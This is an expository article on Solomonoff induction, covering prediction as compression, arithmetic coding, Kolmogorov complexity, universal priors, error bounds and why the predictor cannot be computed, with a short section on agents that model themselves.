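# Solomonoff induction and its approximations as models of agents that compress

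## Prediction as compression

Solomonoff induction is an idealised method for predicting the next item in any sequence of data. It considers every computer program that could have produced the data so far and averages their predictions, giving shorter programs more weight. No computer can carry out the method in full, so researchers use it mainly as a standard for judging the predictors they can build. It belongs to algorithmic information theory, the branch of mathematics and computer science that measures the information in an object by the length of the shortest program that outputs it. Anything that predicts data well can also compress it well, and vice versa. The theory builds on this fact, which communications engineers use every day. The fact also raises the question of whether a system that both predicts and acts will end up with a description of itself if it finds short descriptions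 of its own experience.

The data in this theory are usually a bit stream, a sequence of 0s and 1s that arrives one bit at a time. Computers already store text, pictures and sensor readings as bits, so this restriction excludes very little. The environment is the process that generates the stream, and it may be partly random. A predictor takes the bits so far and assigns a probability to each possible value of the next bit.

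### What a prediction costs

The usual score for such predictions is log loss, which is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability the predictor gave to the bit that occurred. The loss is 1 bit for a probability of 1/2, 2 bits for 1/4, about 0.152 bits for 0.9, and zero for 1. If the predictor gave that bit a probability of 0, the loss is infinite and no later success can make up for it.

If a predictor gives probability 0.9 to the correct value of every bit in a 100-bit stream, it loses about 0.152 bits per prediction, or 15.2 bits in total, compared with 100 bits for the raw data. Treating the stream as a single event gives the same total. The predictor gave the whole sequence a probability of 0.9^100, or about 1 in 37,600, and the base-2 logarithm of 37,600 is about 15.2.

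If a predictor assigns probability 0.9 to each of its guesses about a 100-bit sequence, each correct guess adds 0.152 bits to the encoded length and each error adds 3.32. Ten errors bring the total to 46.9 bits, and with 27 errors the encoding is longer than the original sequence.

These losses are also message lengths. A code gives every possible message its own string of bits, called a codeword. For the receiver to know where a codeword stops, no codeword may be the beginning of another. This makes short codewords scarce, since using "0" as a codeword rules out every other codeword that starts with 0, which is half the supply. A codeword of L bits uses up a share of 2 to the power of minus L, and the shares cannot add up to more than 1. Probabilities have the same limit. Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira (2026) explain in *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* that an outcome of probability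 p can have a codeword of roughly log2(1/p) bits, and that valid code lengths can be converted into probabilities.

Claude Shannon proved in 1948 that no such code can have an average length shorter than the entropy of the source, which is the average of log2(1/p) under the true probabilities. If an environment produces each bit independently and 90% of them are 1s on average, 100 bits have an entropy of 46.9 bits, as in the example above. A predictor that gave 0 and 1 equal probability would need 100 bits. The extra 53.1 bits are the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the predictor's probabilities are from the true ones.

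### Arithmetic coding

A table of codewords for all 100-bit messages would have 2^100 rows. Arithmetic coding produces codewords of almost the same length without the table, using only the predictor's probabilities for each successive bit.

The encoder starts with the interval from 0 to 1. At each step it divides the current interval in proportion to the predicted probabilities of 0 and 1, and keeps the piece for the bit that actually occurs. If the predictor always gives 0 a probability of 0.9 and the message is 001, the first 0 leaves the interval from 0 to 0.9, and the second leaves 0 to 0.81. The final 1 leaves the top tenth of that, from 0.729 to 0.81. The width of this interval, 0.081, equals 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1, the probability of the whole message. The encoder then sends just enough binary digits to specify a range inside the interval, in this case 11000, which represents the range from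 0.75 to 0.78125. The decoder runs the same predictor and makes the same divisions. Because 0.75 falls in the piece for 0 at the first two steps and the piece for 1 at the third, the decoder recovers 001, provided it is given the message's length.

The five-bit code is longer than the three-bit message it encodes, partly because the 1 at the end was unlikely and partly because of rounding to whole binary digits. The extra length from rounding does not grow with the message. According to *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023), the code for a sequence is as long as its total log loss, rounded up, plus one bit, so the 100-bit stream with its loss of 15.2 fits into 17 bits. Computers' limited precision adds a little more length, but too little to matter in 32-bit or 64-bit arithmetic.

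The guarantee covers every individual sequence, not only the average, as *Compressing combinatorial objects* (2016) points out. It also explains why arithmetic coding suits confident predictors better than Huffman coding, which gives each symbol a whole number of bits. *An Introduction to Neural Data Compression* (2022) puts the overhead of arithmetic coding at 2/n bits per symbol for a message of n symbols, against 1 bit per symbol for Huffman coding. The difference is large on a stream of single bits, because a Huffman code that encodes them one at a time uses at least one bit for each, however good the predictions are.

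Goldberg and colleagues note that decoding stays correct as long as the encoder and decoder obtain the same probabilities, even if those probabilities are inaccurate, and that accuracy affects only the length of the code. One can therefore read the code length as a measure of the predictor's accuracy.

A compressor can also be turned into a predictor. One appends each candidate for the next symbol to the data so far and measures how much the compressed file grows. If a 0 would add 1 bit and a 1 would add 4 bits, their weights are 1/2 and 1/16, and after rescaling the 0 has a probability of 8/9. Delétang and colleagues do this with gzip, an ordinary file compressor. They also observe that training a language model already minimises log loss, which amounts to training it to compress.

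### When nobody knows the right predictor

In practice, nobody knows beforehand which predictor suits the environment. A Bayesian mixture is the standard way to handle this uncertainty. It starts with a list of hypotheses, each itself a predictor, and gives them prior weights that add up to 1. Its prediction is the weighted average of theirs. After each bit, it multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the probability that hypothesis gave to the bit, then rescales the weights so they add up to 1 again.

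A mixture of two hypotheses shows the effect. One hypothesis assigns probability 0.9 to a 1 at every step, the other assigns 0.5, and each starts with weight 1/2. The mixture first predicts a 1 with probability 0.7. After ten 1s in a row, the first hypothesis has 99.7% of the weight, and the mixture predicts another 1 with probability just under 0.9.

Not knowing in advance which hypothesis is right adds only a limited amount to the mixture's loss. If a hypothesis has prior weight w, the mixture gives any sequence at least w times the probability that the hypothesis gives it. Taking logarithms, the mixture's total log loss exceeds that hypothesis's loss by at most log2(1/w) bits. With two equally weighted hypotheses the excess is at most 1 bit, and with 1,024 it is at most 10 bits, however long the stream is. Genewein, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained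 Neural Networks*, describe this excess as a one-time penalty. If the true environment is on the list, the average error per step therefore shrinks towards zero. If it is not, the same bound still holds relative to the best hypothesis on the list, but that hypothesis may predict poorly. The list should therefore be long, which raises the problem of how to divide the prior weight over it.

### The shortest program

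Kolmogorov complexity measures a single string directly, without requiring a source that assigns it a probability. The definition uses Turing machines, which are simple idealised computers with unlimited memory. A program is a finite string of bits that a machine reads as instructions. Some Turing machines, called universal machines, can imitate all the others. *Meaningful Information* defines a universal machine using a numbered list of all Turing machines. Given the number of a machine and a program for it, the universal machine outputs whatever that machine would have output. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes a chosen universal machine output x.

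Grünwald, in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, compares three strings of 10,000 bits. The first repeats 0001 2,500 times. A one-line loop of 43 characters prints it, which is 344 bits at eight bits per character, and a longer string with the same pattern would need only a larger number in the loop. The second comes from tosses of a fair coin. With overwhelming probability, its shortest program is little more than an instruction to print the string, with the whole string written out. The third has about four times as many 0s as 1s but no other pattern, and arithmetic coding compresses it to about 7,200 bits.

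Most strings are like the second. There are fewer than 2^(n − 10) programs shorter than n − 10 bits, so fewer than one in 1,024 n-bit strings can be shortened by more than ten bits.

A string can also look random and still have a short program. The digits of π are a familiar example. Another, from Goldberg and colleagues, is the sequence made by writing the binary numbers 0, 1, 10, 11, 100 and so on one after the other. A few lines of code can generate this sequence indefinitely, but LZ78, a general-purpose compression method from 1978, does not compress it in the long run. LZ78 is guaranteed to reach a code length per symbol that approaches the entropy rate for every source whose statistics are stable over time. It captures statistical regularity, but the counting sequence is regular in a different way. Kolmogorov complexity covers every regularity that a program can express, but no program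 can compute it for all strings.

Switching from one universal machine to another changes K(x) by at most a constant that does not depend on x, because each machine can run an interpreter for the other. The constant is negligible for long strings but can dominate K(x) for short ones. Grünwald lists this dependence on arbitrary details of the programming language among the reasons the ideal theory is not practically applicable.

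### Paying for the hypothesis

A two-part code first describes a hypothesis H and then describes the data D with the help of H. Its length is L(H) + L(D|H), where the second term is the log loss of H on the data. For Grünwald's third string, the hypothesis "fair coin" takes almost no bits to state, but the data then take all 10,000 bits. A hypothesis that contains the entire string leaves no data to describe, but takes some 10,000 bits to state. The hypothesis "each bit is a 1 with probability 0.2" gives the shortest total of the three, with perhaps a few dozen bits for the hypothesis and about 7,200 for the data. Curve fitting involves the same trade-off. Some polynomial of high enough degree passes exactly through any set of points with distinct x-values, but its coefficients take more bits to write down than the better fit saves, unless the points really do follow such a curve.

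The length L(H) of a hypothesis can be large under one code and small under another, and Grünwald warns that the procedure is then in danger of becoming arbitrary. Algorithmic information theory defines L(H) as the length of a program for H on a universal machine, which removes the arbitrariness up to the constant just mentioned.

Giving each hypothesis a prior weight of w = 2^(-L), where L is the length of its program in bits, connects two-part codes to Bayesian mixtures. The mixture's excess loss over any hypothesis is at most log2(1/w) = L bits, so its total loss is never more than that of the best two-part code. It is usually a little less, because the mixture keeps all the hypotheses while the two-part code uses only one. Solomonoff induction is this mixture taken over all programs.

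### Solomonoff's problem

Ray Solomonoff (1926–2009) studied physics at the University of Chicago, where he discussed induction with the philosopher Rudolf Carnap. Gács and Vitányi (2011), in *Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926-2009*, recount that at the 1956 Dartmouth meeting, which gave artificial intelligence its name, he asked John McCarthy, one of the organisers, how to predict the continuation of a sequence from its beginning. McCarthy replied that if one saw a machine produce that beginning and then carry on, its continuation would surely be a reasonable guess. This did not settle the problem, because many machines produce the same beginning and then diverge. Solomonoff presented his solution in a 1960 report and a two-part journal article in 1964. The first part, *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I* (Solomonoff, 1964), argued that almost all problems of induction amount to extending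 a long sequence of symbols. It proposed to set the prior probability of a sequence by the lengths of the inputs that make a universal machine produce it. The proposal addressed a gap in Bayes's rule, which explains how to revise probabilities but not how to choose the initial ones. The article offered few rigorous results, and the main theorem came later. Vitányi, in *A General System for Machine Learning*, describes Kolmogorov complexity as "a side product" for Solomonoff; Andrei Kolmogorov reached the idea independently a few years afterwards.

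### Agents that compress

Solomonoff's predictor only predicts observations, whereas a compressing agent also acts. It chooses its actions using a compressed model of its history, which consists of its past observations and actions. That model usually includes a world model, which represents how the environment works and predicts what the agent will observe. For example, the history of a robot with a camera and an arm contains images and motor commands, and a world model that captures how objects fall and roll lets the robot encode the images in fewer bits.

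The robot's own arm also appears in those images, and it moves when the robot issues commands. A self-model is the part of a world model that represents the system holding it, which here includes the arm, the camera and perhaps the process that selects the commands. A world model could represent the arm, or even the whole robot, accurately and still treat it as one more object in the room. A world model is self-aware, in a sense that doesn't imply feeling, if it also treats its self-model as standing for the system itself, so that a prediction about that robot counts as a prediction about what this system will do and observe.

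Two-part codes let us use bit counts to ask whether good compression of experience leads a system to represent itself. Suppose a self-model takes 5,000 bits to write down and lowers the log loss by a tenth of a bit per observation. The self-model must be used for 50,000 observations before it saves as many bits as it adds, so the best two-part description of any shorter history leaves it out. Whether an agent that compresses well will model itself then depends on how much of its experience reflects its own workings, and on whether something shorter, such as a list of correlations between commands and images, would save the same bits.

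## How Solomonoff induction predicts

A mixture of all programs requires a rule for turning programs into probabilities. Solomonoff (2003), in *Three Kinds of Probabilistic Induction*, gets this rule by running a universal machine on random input. The machine reads an input tape and writes an output tape, each in one direction only, and can move freely on a work tape. It cannot erase output, so further input can only lengthen what it has printed. A machine with this property is called monotone.

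Suppose someone fills the input tape by tossing a fair coin. The universal prior of a string x, written M(x), is the probability that the output then begins with x. Any particular string of L bits has probability 2^(-L) of standing at the start of the tape, so M(x) is a sum of such terms, one for each program that prints x. There is a danger of counting the same coin tosses twice. If the input 0110 already makes the machine print x, then 01100 and 01101 do so as well, but the weight of 0110 already includes both. Solomonoff therefore counts only minimal programs, which no longer print x if one drops their last bit:

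M(x) = the sum of 2^(-length of p) over all minimal programs p whose output begins with x.

The output may continue past x, and the predictions come from these continuations. The probability that the next bit is a 1 is M(x1) / M(x), where x1 is the string x followed by a 1.

In *Machine Super Intelligence*, Legg (2008) compares two programs in the language C. A 28-character loop prints 1s forever, while a program for the digits of π would be at least ten times as long. At eight bits per character and ten times the length, the π program takes 2,240 bits to the loop's 224, so its starting weight is smaller by a factor of 2^2016. If the data are the binary digits of π, the first 0 eliminates the loop, and the main rival is a short program that copies random input bits to the output. Each new digit requires one more random bit to match, so that program's weight halves each time. After roughly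 2,200 digits the π program overtakes it, and from then on the predictor gives most of its probability to the correct next digit.

### Programs that fall silent

Some programs print x and then run forever without printing anything more. Their weight counts towards M(x) but not towards M(x0) or M(x1), so the probabilities of the two possible next bits can add up to less than 1.

A small monotone machine shows the effect. If its input starts with 1, it prints 1s forever. If the input starts with 01, it copies all later input bits to the output. If the input starts with 00, it prints 11 and then nothing more. Three minimal programs produce output that begins with 11: 1, with weight 1/2; 0111, with weight 1/16; and 00, with weight 1/4. Their weights add up to 13/16. For 111 the sum is 1/2 + 1/32 = 17/32, and for 110 it is only 1/32. After seeing 11, the predictor gives a further 1 the probability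 17/26, or about 0.65, and a 0 the probability 1/26, or about 0.04. The remaining 0.31 comes from the program 00, which prints nothing after 11.

A function that loses probability in this way is a semi-measure. It satisfies M(x0) + M(x1) ≤ M(x), whereas the two sides are equal for an ordinary probability measure. Solomonoff corrected this by normalisation, which rescales the two predictions at each step so that they add up to 1. In the small machine, this turns 17/26 and 1/26 into 17/18 and 1/18. One can approach the unnormalised M(x) steadily from below by running all programs for longer and longer and adding the weight of each one that prints x. Legg notes that normalisation has the drawback of losing this property.

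Leonid Levin found a reason to keep the silent programs in the mixture instead of using only proper computable measures, meaning those whose probabilities a program can calculate to any desired accuracy. *Some Theorems on the Algorithmic Approach to Probability Theory and Information Theory* (Levin, 2010), the English translation of a 1971 dissertation, shows that no computable measure can stay within a constant factor of all the others. The wider class of semi-measures that a program can approximate from below does contain such a universal member. M is one, although it is not computable.

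### The same predictor as a mixture

The machine's input does two jobs. Its opening bits select a hypothesis, and any bits after that supply the randomness the hypothesis needs. In the small machine, 01 selects the hypothesis "fair coin" and the following bits are the tosses. A universal machine does the same on a larger scale: its opening bits encode the number of some monotone machine, which it then imitates on the rest of the input. Grouping the terms of M(x) by those opening bits gives a Bayesian mixture,

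M(x) = the sum of w(ν) × ν(x) over all hypotheses ν,

where ν(x) is the probability that the hypothesis ν gives to x, and w(ν) is 2 to the power of minus the number of bits that select it.

The mixture can also be the starting point. Legg lists all the semi-measures that can be approximated from below and gives each semi-measure ν the weight 2^(-K(ν)), where K(ν) is the Kolmogorov complexity of its number in the list. Weighting by the size of the number would wrongly penalize 2^1000, which is easy to describe, more than a much smaller number with 100 random binary digits, which is harder to describe. The resulting mixture, usually written ξ, agrees with M up to a constant factor. *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) presents the stronger result that the priors that come from universal monotone machines are exactly those that come from mixtures over this class with computable weights.

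In a 1964 article, Solomonoff proposed four models of induction. He thought it likely, but was not certain, that the first was equivalent to the other three. According to Sterkenburg, one of the four was already a mixture over computable measures, and Levin later supplied the precise framework. In letters to Kolmogorov written between August 1970 and January 1971, and translated in *Algorithmic information theory and martingales* (2009), Levin traced the universal semi-measure to an article he had written with A. K. Zvonkin. Solomonoff added the main theorem about prediction errors in 1978.

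### A worked example

Suppose there are only three hypotheses. The program for "all ones" is 5 bits long, the program for "ten ones, then zeros" is 12 bits, and the program for "fair coin" is 3 bits. The data so far are ten 1s. Each hypothesis's current weight is its prior weight times the probability it gave to the data.

| Hypothesis | Prior weight | Probability of ten 1s | Current weight | Share of total | Probability of another 1 |
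|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ones | 2^(-5) = 1/32 | 1 | 256/8192 | 98.8% | 1 |
| Ten ones, then zeros | 2^(-12) = 1/4096 | 1 | 2/8192 | 0.8% | 0 |
| Fair coin | 2^(-3) = 1/8 | 1/1024 | 1/8192 | 0.4% | 1/2 |

The weights are in the ratio 256 to 2 to 1, so the probability that the eleventh bit is a 1 is (256 + 0 + 0.5) / 259, or about 0.99.

At the start, "fair coin" had 80% of the total weight because its program is the shortest. Each 1 halved its weight and left the other two weights unchanged, so "fair coin" had the same weight as "all ones" after two bits and less after three. "Ten ones, then zeros" has fitted the data perfectly so far, and it has 1/128 the weight of "all ones" only because its program is 7 bits longer.

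If the eleventh bit is a 0, the predictor has a log loss of 6.7 bits. The probability of "all ones" then drops permanently to zero, that of "ten ones, then zeros" rises to 80%, and the predictor assigns probability 0.9 to another 0. It can adjust after one unexpected bit because it had kept some probability on the less likely explanation.

### Dominance and regret

The guarantees for Solomonoff induction rest on dominance, the inequality behind the limit on any Bayesian mixture's excess loss:

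ξ(x) ≥ w(ν) × ν(x), for every hypothesis ν and every string x.

The mixture assigns any sequence at least w(ν) times the probability that ν assigns it, because the other terms of the mixture cannot be negative. Its excess log loss over ν, or regret, is therefore at most log2(1/w(ν)), which is K(ν) bits with the weights 2^(-K(ν)). For example, if a forecasting program has a 500-bit description, Solomonoff induction's total loss will never exceed the program's by more than 500 bits, even over a billion observations.

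The proof does not depend on where the data come from. Sterkenburg therefore distinguishes the predictor's reliability from its optimality. Reliability means that its probabilities approach the true ones if the environment is computable. Optimality means that its loss stays close to that of any computable predictor on any data. Sterkenburg points out that, despite this optimality, the mixture may fail to predict a sequence perfectly in the limit even when some predictor in the pool does.

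The regret bound helps even when no program can compute the environment. Consider a coin whose chance of landing 1 is an uncomputable number. Laplace's rule, which gives the next 1 the probability (k + 1)/(n + 2) after k ones in n tosses, is a computable predictor, and its total loss exceeds that of the best fixed bias by at most log2(n + 1) bits. Solomonoff induction loses at most a constant number of bits more than Laplace's rule. Over a million tosses, its loss therefore exceeds that of the best fixed bias by at most about 20 bits plus the constant. Hutter (2007), in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, argues more generally that the universal mixture performs well in uncomputable environments.

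### From log loss to squared error

In a deterministic environment, which produces one fixed computable sequence, the correct hypothesis has no log loss, so the total loss of the mixture is at most K bits, where K is the complexity of the sequence. The predictor loses more than 1 bit whenever it gives the actual next bit a probability below 1/2, so it can favour the wrong bit fewer than K times in the whole infinite sequence. Chernov, Hutter and Schmidhuber (2007), in *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors*, explain that one cannot expect a much better bound because each observation provides at most one bit of information about the environment, and there are K bits to learn.

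In a random environment, even a perfect predictor loses bits on coin tosses, so the sensible target is the true probability of the next bit. Let μ be a computable environment, and let p be its probability that the next bit is a 1 given the data so far. Let q be the probability that the mixture gives to the same event.

1. By dominance, ln(μ(x)/ξ(x)) ≤ K(μ) ln 2 for every string x. Averaging over strings that μ produces leaves the limit unchanged, so the expected excess loss of the mixture is at most K(μ) ln 2 in natural-log units.
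2. The probability of a string is the product of the probabilities of its successive bits. Its logarithm is a sum, so the expected excess loss splits into one Kullback–Leibler divergence for each step.
3. For a choice between two outcomes, that divergence is at least 2(p − q)², a result known as Pinsker's inequality.

Adding up over all steps gives Solomonoff's convergence theorem:

the expected total of (p − q)² ≤ (ln 2 / 2) × K(μ), or about 0.35 K(μ).

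Legg uses this form, which counts the squared error for only one of the two bit values. Chernov and colleagues add up the squared errors for every possible symbol. With two symbols this can double the total, and their limit is K(μ) ln 2, or about 0.69 K(μ). For the same predictions, an environment with a 100-bit description thus has a limit of 34.7 under the first convention and 69.3 under the second. Both constants assume that the weight of μ is exactly 2^(-K(μ)). If the weight is instead derived from random input to a machine, it may differ by a constant factor, so Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, allow for an additive constant in the limit. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, state only that the limit is of order K(μ), and show that a predictor that only approximates the mixture can do far worse in rare environments.

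Good probabilities also lead to good decisions, at least where the decisions don't influence the data. Hutter considers a predictor that must choose an answer at each step and incurs a loss between 0 and 1 depending on what happens. Let A be the total expected loss of someone who knows μ and always chooses the best answer. The square root of the mixture's total expected loss exceeds the square root of A by at most the square root of 2 K(μ) ln 2. For K(μ) = 100, this difference is at most 11.8, so if A is 10,000, the mixture's expected loss is at most about 12,500. If A is a million, the limit is about 1,023,700, which is 2.4% more than A.

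### When the errors come

The theorem guarantees that the total error over an infinite future is finite. With probability 1, the predictions therefore converge to the true probabilities in every computable environment. The theorem does not guarantee that the errors come early. In the three-hypothesis example, suppose the data are ten 1s followed by 0s forever. After normalising the three prior weights, the total log loss is 9.3 bits, and 6.7 of those fall on the eleventh bit, when the predictor was most confident of another 1. A sequence of a million 1s followed by 0s has a slightly longer program, and its largest loss comes about a million steps later.

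The finite total guarantees only that the average error over the first n bits shrinks at least as fast as 1/n. Solomonoff concluded that the errors in individual bits must shrink faster than 1/n, but this doesn't strictly follow, because isolated large errors can still occur arbitrarily late if they become rare enough. Chernov and colleagues argue that the class of environments is too wide to say anything useful about accuracy at a particular time. For a narrow class, such as independent tosses of one biased coin, the error after n tosses is typically of order 1/√n.

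The expected number of large errors is bounded. For the environment with the 100-bit description, the expected number of steps at which q differs from p by more than 0.1 (a squared error above 0.01) is at most 34.7/0.01, or about 3,470. Hutter's definition of rapid convergence turns this into a probability bound, with at most a 5% chance of more than about 69,300 such steps anywhere in the sequence. Hutter also cites a sharper result for a different measure of error, the squared differences between the square roots of the probabilities. The chance that their total exceeds K(μ) ln 2 by 10 or more is below 1%.

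Levin calculated that, under the universal prior, the probability of a 1 after n 0s in a row is typically about 1/n, up to factors that grow like the square of the logarithm of n. The probability can be noticeably higher when n has a short description, as a million does, because a million 0s followed by a 1 has a shorter program than most strings of the same form and similar length. Levin warns against applying this estimate to sunrises. Ten thousand years of daily sunrises would suggest a probability of about 1 in 3,650,000 that the Sun won't rise the next day, but only to someone who knew nothing else about the Sun.

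For some data the bound is far too loose. Chernov and colleagues imagine a stream in which every symbol is the same complicated picture, 512 by 512 pixels in full colour. A picture of that size without any pattern has a complexity of about 6.3 million bits, so Solomonoff's theorem allows a total error in the millions, even though anyone who had seen the picture a few times would expect it again. Chernov and colleagues' own bound replaces K(μ) with the complexity of μ given the data so far, plus a small term for the length of those data. After the first picture, the remaining complexity is close to zero, and so is the limit on future errors.

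Errors can rise again when a stream changes its subject. Solomonoff describes a system that answers questions about algebra until its errors are small and is then given questions about linguistics. A source that can handle both subjects has a longer description than one that handles only algebra, so the theorem's limit on total error already allowed for the new errors. The algebra questions alone could not have shown this, just as a long run of accurate predictions does not show how much of the error total remains.

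### Changing the machine

All these limits depend on program lengths, and program lengths depend on the universal machine. The invariance theorem limits the effect on the universal prior to a constant factor, just as it limits the effect on Kolmogorov complexity to a constant number of bits. If an interpreter of c bits makes a universal machine U behave like another one, V, then

M_U(x) ≥ 2^(-c) × M_V(x), for every string x,

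and the total log loss under U exceeds that under V by at most c bits. The same reasoning with the machines exchanged gives a limit in the other direction. Levin credits Kolmogorov with the theorem in its original form, for the complexity of strings, and Solomonoff with an independent proof in slightly different terms.

A constant number of bits can still decide a prediction when there is little data. Suppose two program lengths in the worked example were swapped, so that "ten ones, then zeros" took 5 bits and "all ones" took 12. After ten 1s, the probability of another 1 would be 5/518 instead of 513/518. If the eleventh bit were a 1, the predictor would lose 6.7 bits on it and then give the next 1 a probability of 0.9. On an endless run of 1s, the swap adds 7 bits to the total loss (before normalisation), which is exactly the difference in program length, and almost all of that extra loss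 comes at the eleventh bit.

In a computable environment, the predictions from any two universal machines converge to the true probabilities with probability 1. Sterkenburg notes that two universal priors still never agree on some individual sequences, and that the invariance theorem guarantees nothing about a particular finite string if one can choose the machine after the string is fixed. Which machine to choose is still disputed.

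### Occam and Epicurus

Writers on Solomonoff induction often present the universal prior as combining two old pieces of advice. One is Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simpler explanations, which the prior follows by giving shorter programs more weight. The other is the Greek philosopher Epicurus's recommendation to keep every theory consistent with the observations. Sterkenburg traces its usual modern wording to Ming Li and Paul Vitányi in 1992. In Bayesian terms, it means that no hypothesis on the list may start with a weight of zero, because Bayes's rule could never raise that weight. This is compatible with Occam's razor, which only affects how large each weight is.

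An older way to be impartial is to give all hypotheses equal weight. Legg shows that the result depends on how one describes the problem. If a coin may be biased towards heads, biased towards tails or fair, equal weights give "fair" a probability of 1/3, but this rises to 1/2 if one describes the possibilities as just "biased" and "fair". Weights based on program length change by at most a constant factor under such simple redescriptions. Equal positive weights are also impossible for an infinite list of hypotheses, since the total cannot exceed 1. Under any prior over such a list, only finitely many hypotheses can have a weight at or above any given positive threshold, so some preference for the early items is unavoidable.

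Sterkenburg doubts that simplicity explains why the predictor works. Short programs get high weights because the input tape is filled by flipping a fair coin. A coin that lands 1 nine times out of ten would give a long program full of 1s more weight than a shorter one full of 0s, yet with suitable machines it yields exactly the same class of universal priors. The proofs of the regret and error bounds use only dominance, which any positive weights over the same hypotheses would provide. On this view, the universal prior succeeds because it includes so many hypotheses, and the proofs don't depend on interpreting its weights as a measure of simplicity.

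The objection is right about the proofs, but the weights do determine where the predictor learns quickly. Its error limit is small in environments with short descriptions on the chosen machine and large in the rest. This defends Occam's razor only if actual environments have short descriptions on that machine, which the theorem does not establish.

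## Why Solomonoff induction cannot be computed

In 1963 the philosopher Hilary Putnam published an argument against Carnap's inductive logic, a project to find formal rules that determine how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis. According to *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine* (Sterkenburg, 2018), Putnam took Carnap to be looking for a universal learning machine and set out to prove that none can exist. Such a machine would have to eventually detect every computable pattern, and a program would have to be able to calculate its predictions. Putnam showed that no predictor meets both conditions.

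### The diagonal argument

Take any predictor that a program can compute. The following procedure builds a sequence that defeats it:

1. Compute the probability the predictor gives to a 1 as the first bit. If it is below 1/2, write a 1. Otherwise write a 0.
2. Give the predictor the bits written so far, compute its probability for a 1 as the next bit, and apply the same rule.
3. Repeat step 2 forever.

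The procedure that generates the sequence consists of the predictor's own program and a few extra instructions, so the sequence is computable. But the predictor never gives the bit that comes next a probability above 1/2. Its log loss is therefore at least 1 bit at every step, so it does no better than tossing a coin.

The procedure easily produces a sequence that Laplace's rule, the (k + 1)/(n + 2) formula for coin tosses, predicts badly. The rule starts by assigning probability 1/2 to a 1, so the procedure writes a 0. The probability of a 1 is then 1/3, so the procedure writes a 1, which brings the probability back to 1/2. The result is 010101 repeated forever. Laplace's rule has a total log loss of 103 bits on the first 100 bits of this sequence, even though the pattern is obvious.

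Mixing Laplace's rule half and half with the hypothesis "alternate, starting with 0" gives a predictor that learns the alternating sequence quickly. But the mixture is also computable, so the procedure can still defeat it, now by producing 10 followed by 010101 forever. Each further fix gives another computable predictor, which the procedure defeats with a different sequence.

Solomonoff induction has a finite total loss on each of these sequences. If a predictor's program is 1,000 bits long and the extra instructions take 100, the sequence that defeats it has a program of 1,100 bits, and Solomonoff induction loses at most about 1,100 bits on it in total. The predictor loses at least 1 bit per step on the same sequence, so its loss reaches 1,100 bits within 1,100 steps and keeps growing. The finite bound also proves that no program can compute Solomonoff induction. If one could, the procedure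 would turn it into a computable sequence on which Solomonoff induction lost at least 1 bit per step forever, which contradicts the bound. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) states the contradiction in terms of the universal prior M. M would give the first t bits a probability of at most 2^(-t), but dominance keeps that probability above a fixed positive number for every t.

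### An escape that almost works

A diagonal argument shows that no program can run all the computable functions that always return an answer, and only those. Suppose a program f could, so that f(i, x) is the answer of function number i to the input x. Then g(x) = f(x, x) + 1 would also be computable and always return an answer, yet it would differ from function number i at the input i, for every i. Sterkenburg points out that the argument fails if the list also contains functions that run forever on some inputs. If g is number i on this longer list, the computation of f(i, i) never ends, so there is no value to contradict.

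Levin's semi-measures rely on the same gap. Running programs for longer can confirm that M(x1) is above a given value, but never that it is below that value, because a program that has not yet printed x1 may still do so. Putnam's procedure requires identifying which bit has the low probability, so it cannot be applied to M. This is why Levin's wider class can contain a universal member.

The same problem arises when we turn the probabilities of strings into predictions. The prediction M(x1)/M(x) is a ratio of two numbers whose estimates both rise as the search finds more programs, so the estimated ratio can rise or fall. Suppose a search has found programs for x with a total weight of 0.10, and programs with 0.08 of that weight continue with a 1. The estimate is 0.8. If the search then finds a program of weight 0.06 that continues with a 0, the estimate drops to 0.5. Another program of weight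 0.04 that continues with a 1 raises it to 0.6.

Leike and Hutter were the first to prove that no algorithm can approximate these predictions from below. Their proof uses sequences in which every bit appears twice in a row. If the predictions could be approximated from below, so could a semi-measure that copies M's predictions for the first bit of each pair and assigns probability 1 to the repeat. M would then dominate this semi-measure, so M's total loss on the repeats would be finite. But an earlier theorem shows that, for some sequence of doubled bits, M's predictions for the repeats fall short of 1 by at least a fixed amount infinitely often, which makes the loss infinite.

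Sterkenburg has a simpler proof, which starts by assuming that a program can approximate the predictions from below. The program works in turns on the probability of another 1 after 1, after 11, after 111 and so on, until one of these estimates exceeds 1/2. This must happen eventually, because an endless run of 1s is computable and Solomonoff induction converges on it. The procedure writes down that run of 1s, adds a 0, and repeats the search with a new run of 1s after the 0. Repeating this forever produces a computable sequence of runs of 1s separated by single 0s, where every 0 comes when the predictor gives a 1 more than half the probability. Each 0 therefore adds more than 1 bit to the predictor's loss, and there are infinitely many 0s. But the total loss on a computable sequence is finite, so the assumption was false. Unlike Putnam's procedure, this one only needs to confirm that a probability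 is high, which approximation from below can do.

### Estimates that settle without notice

The predictions of Solomonoff induction are limit-computable. A program can keep revising its estimate forever and settle on the right value, but nobody can tell when it has settled. Leike and Hutter compare such a program to an anytime algorithm, which can be stopped at any moment for a preliminary answer. That answer will be close to the correct one if the program has run long enough. A later estimate of M itself is never worse than an earlier one, but this is not guaranteed for the predictions.

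The estimated probability can change drastically even after a long computation. Suppose the programs found so far that print x have a total weight of 2^(-30), and 99% of that weight belongs to programs that print a 1 next. Then a 20-bit program that has run for a billion steps without printing anything prints x followed by a 0. Its weight is 1,024 times that of all the others together, so the probability of a 1 falls from 0.99 to about 0.001. No general test can determine in advance whether such a program will ever print anything.

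Normalising M does not help, since the normalised version is also only limit-computable. Excluding programs that eventually stop producing output would require knowing which programs print forever, and Leike and Hutter construct a universal machine for which the resulting prior is not even limit-computable. Widening the class to all limit-computable predictors does not help either, because no predictor in that class is universal for it. Sterkenburg notes that Putnam's argument shows this when given a hypothetical oracle that determines which programs halt, and that some version of the argument rules out a universal predictor at every higher level of computability.

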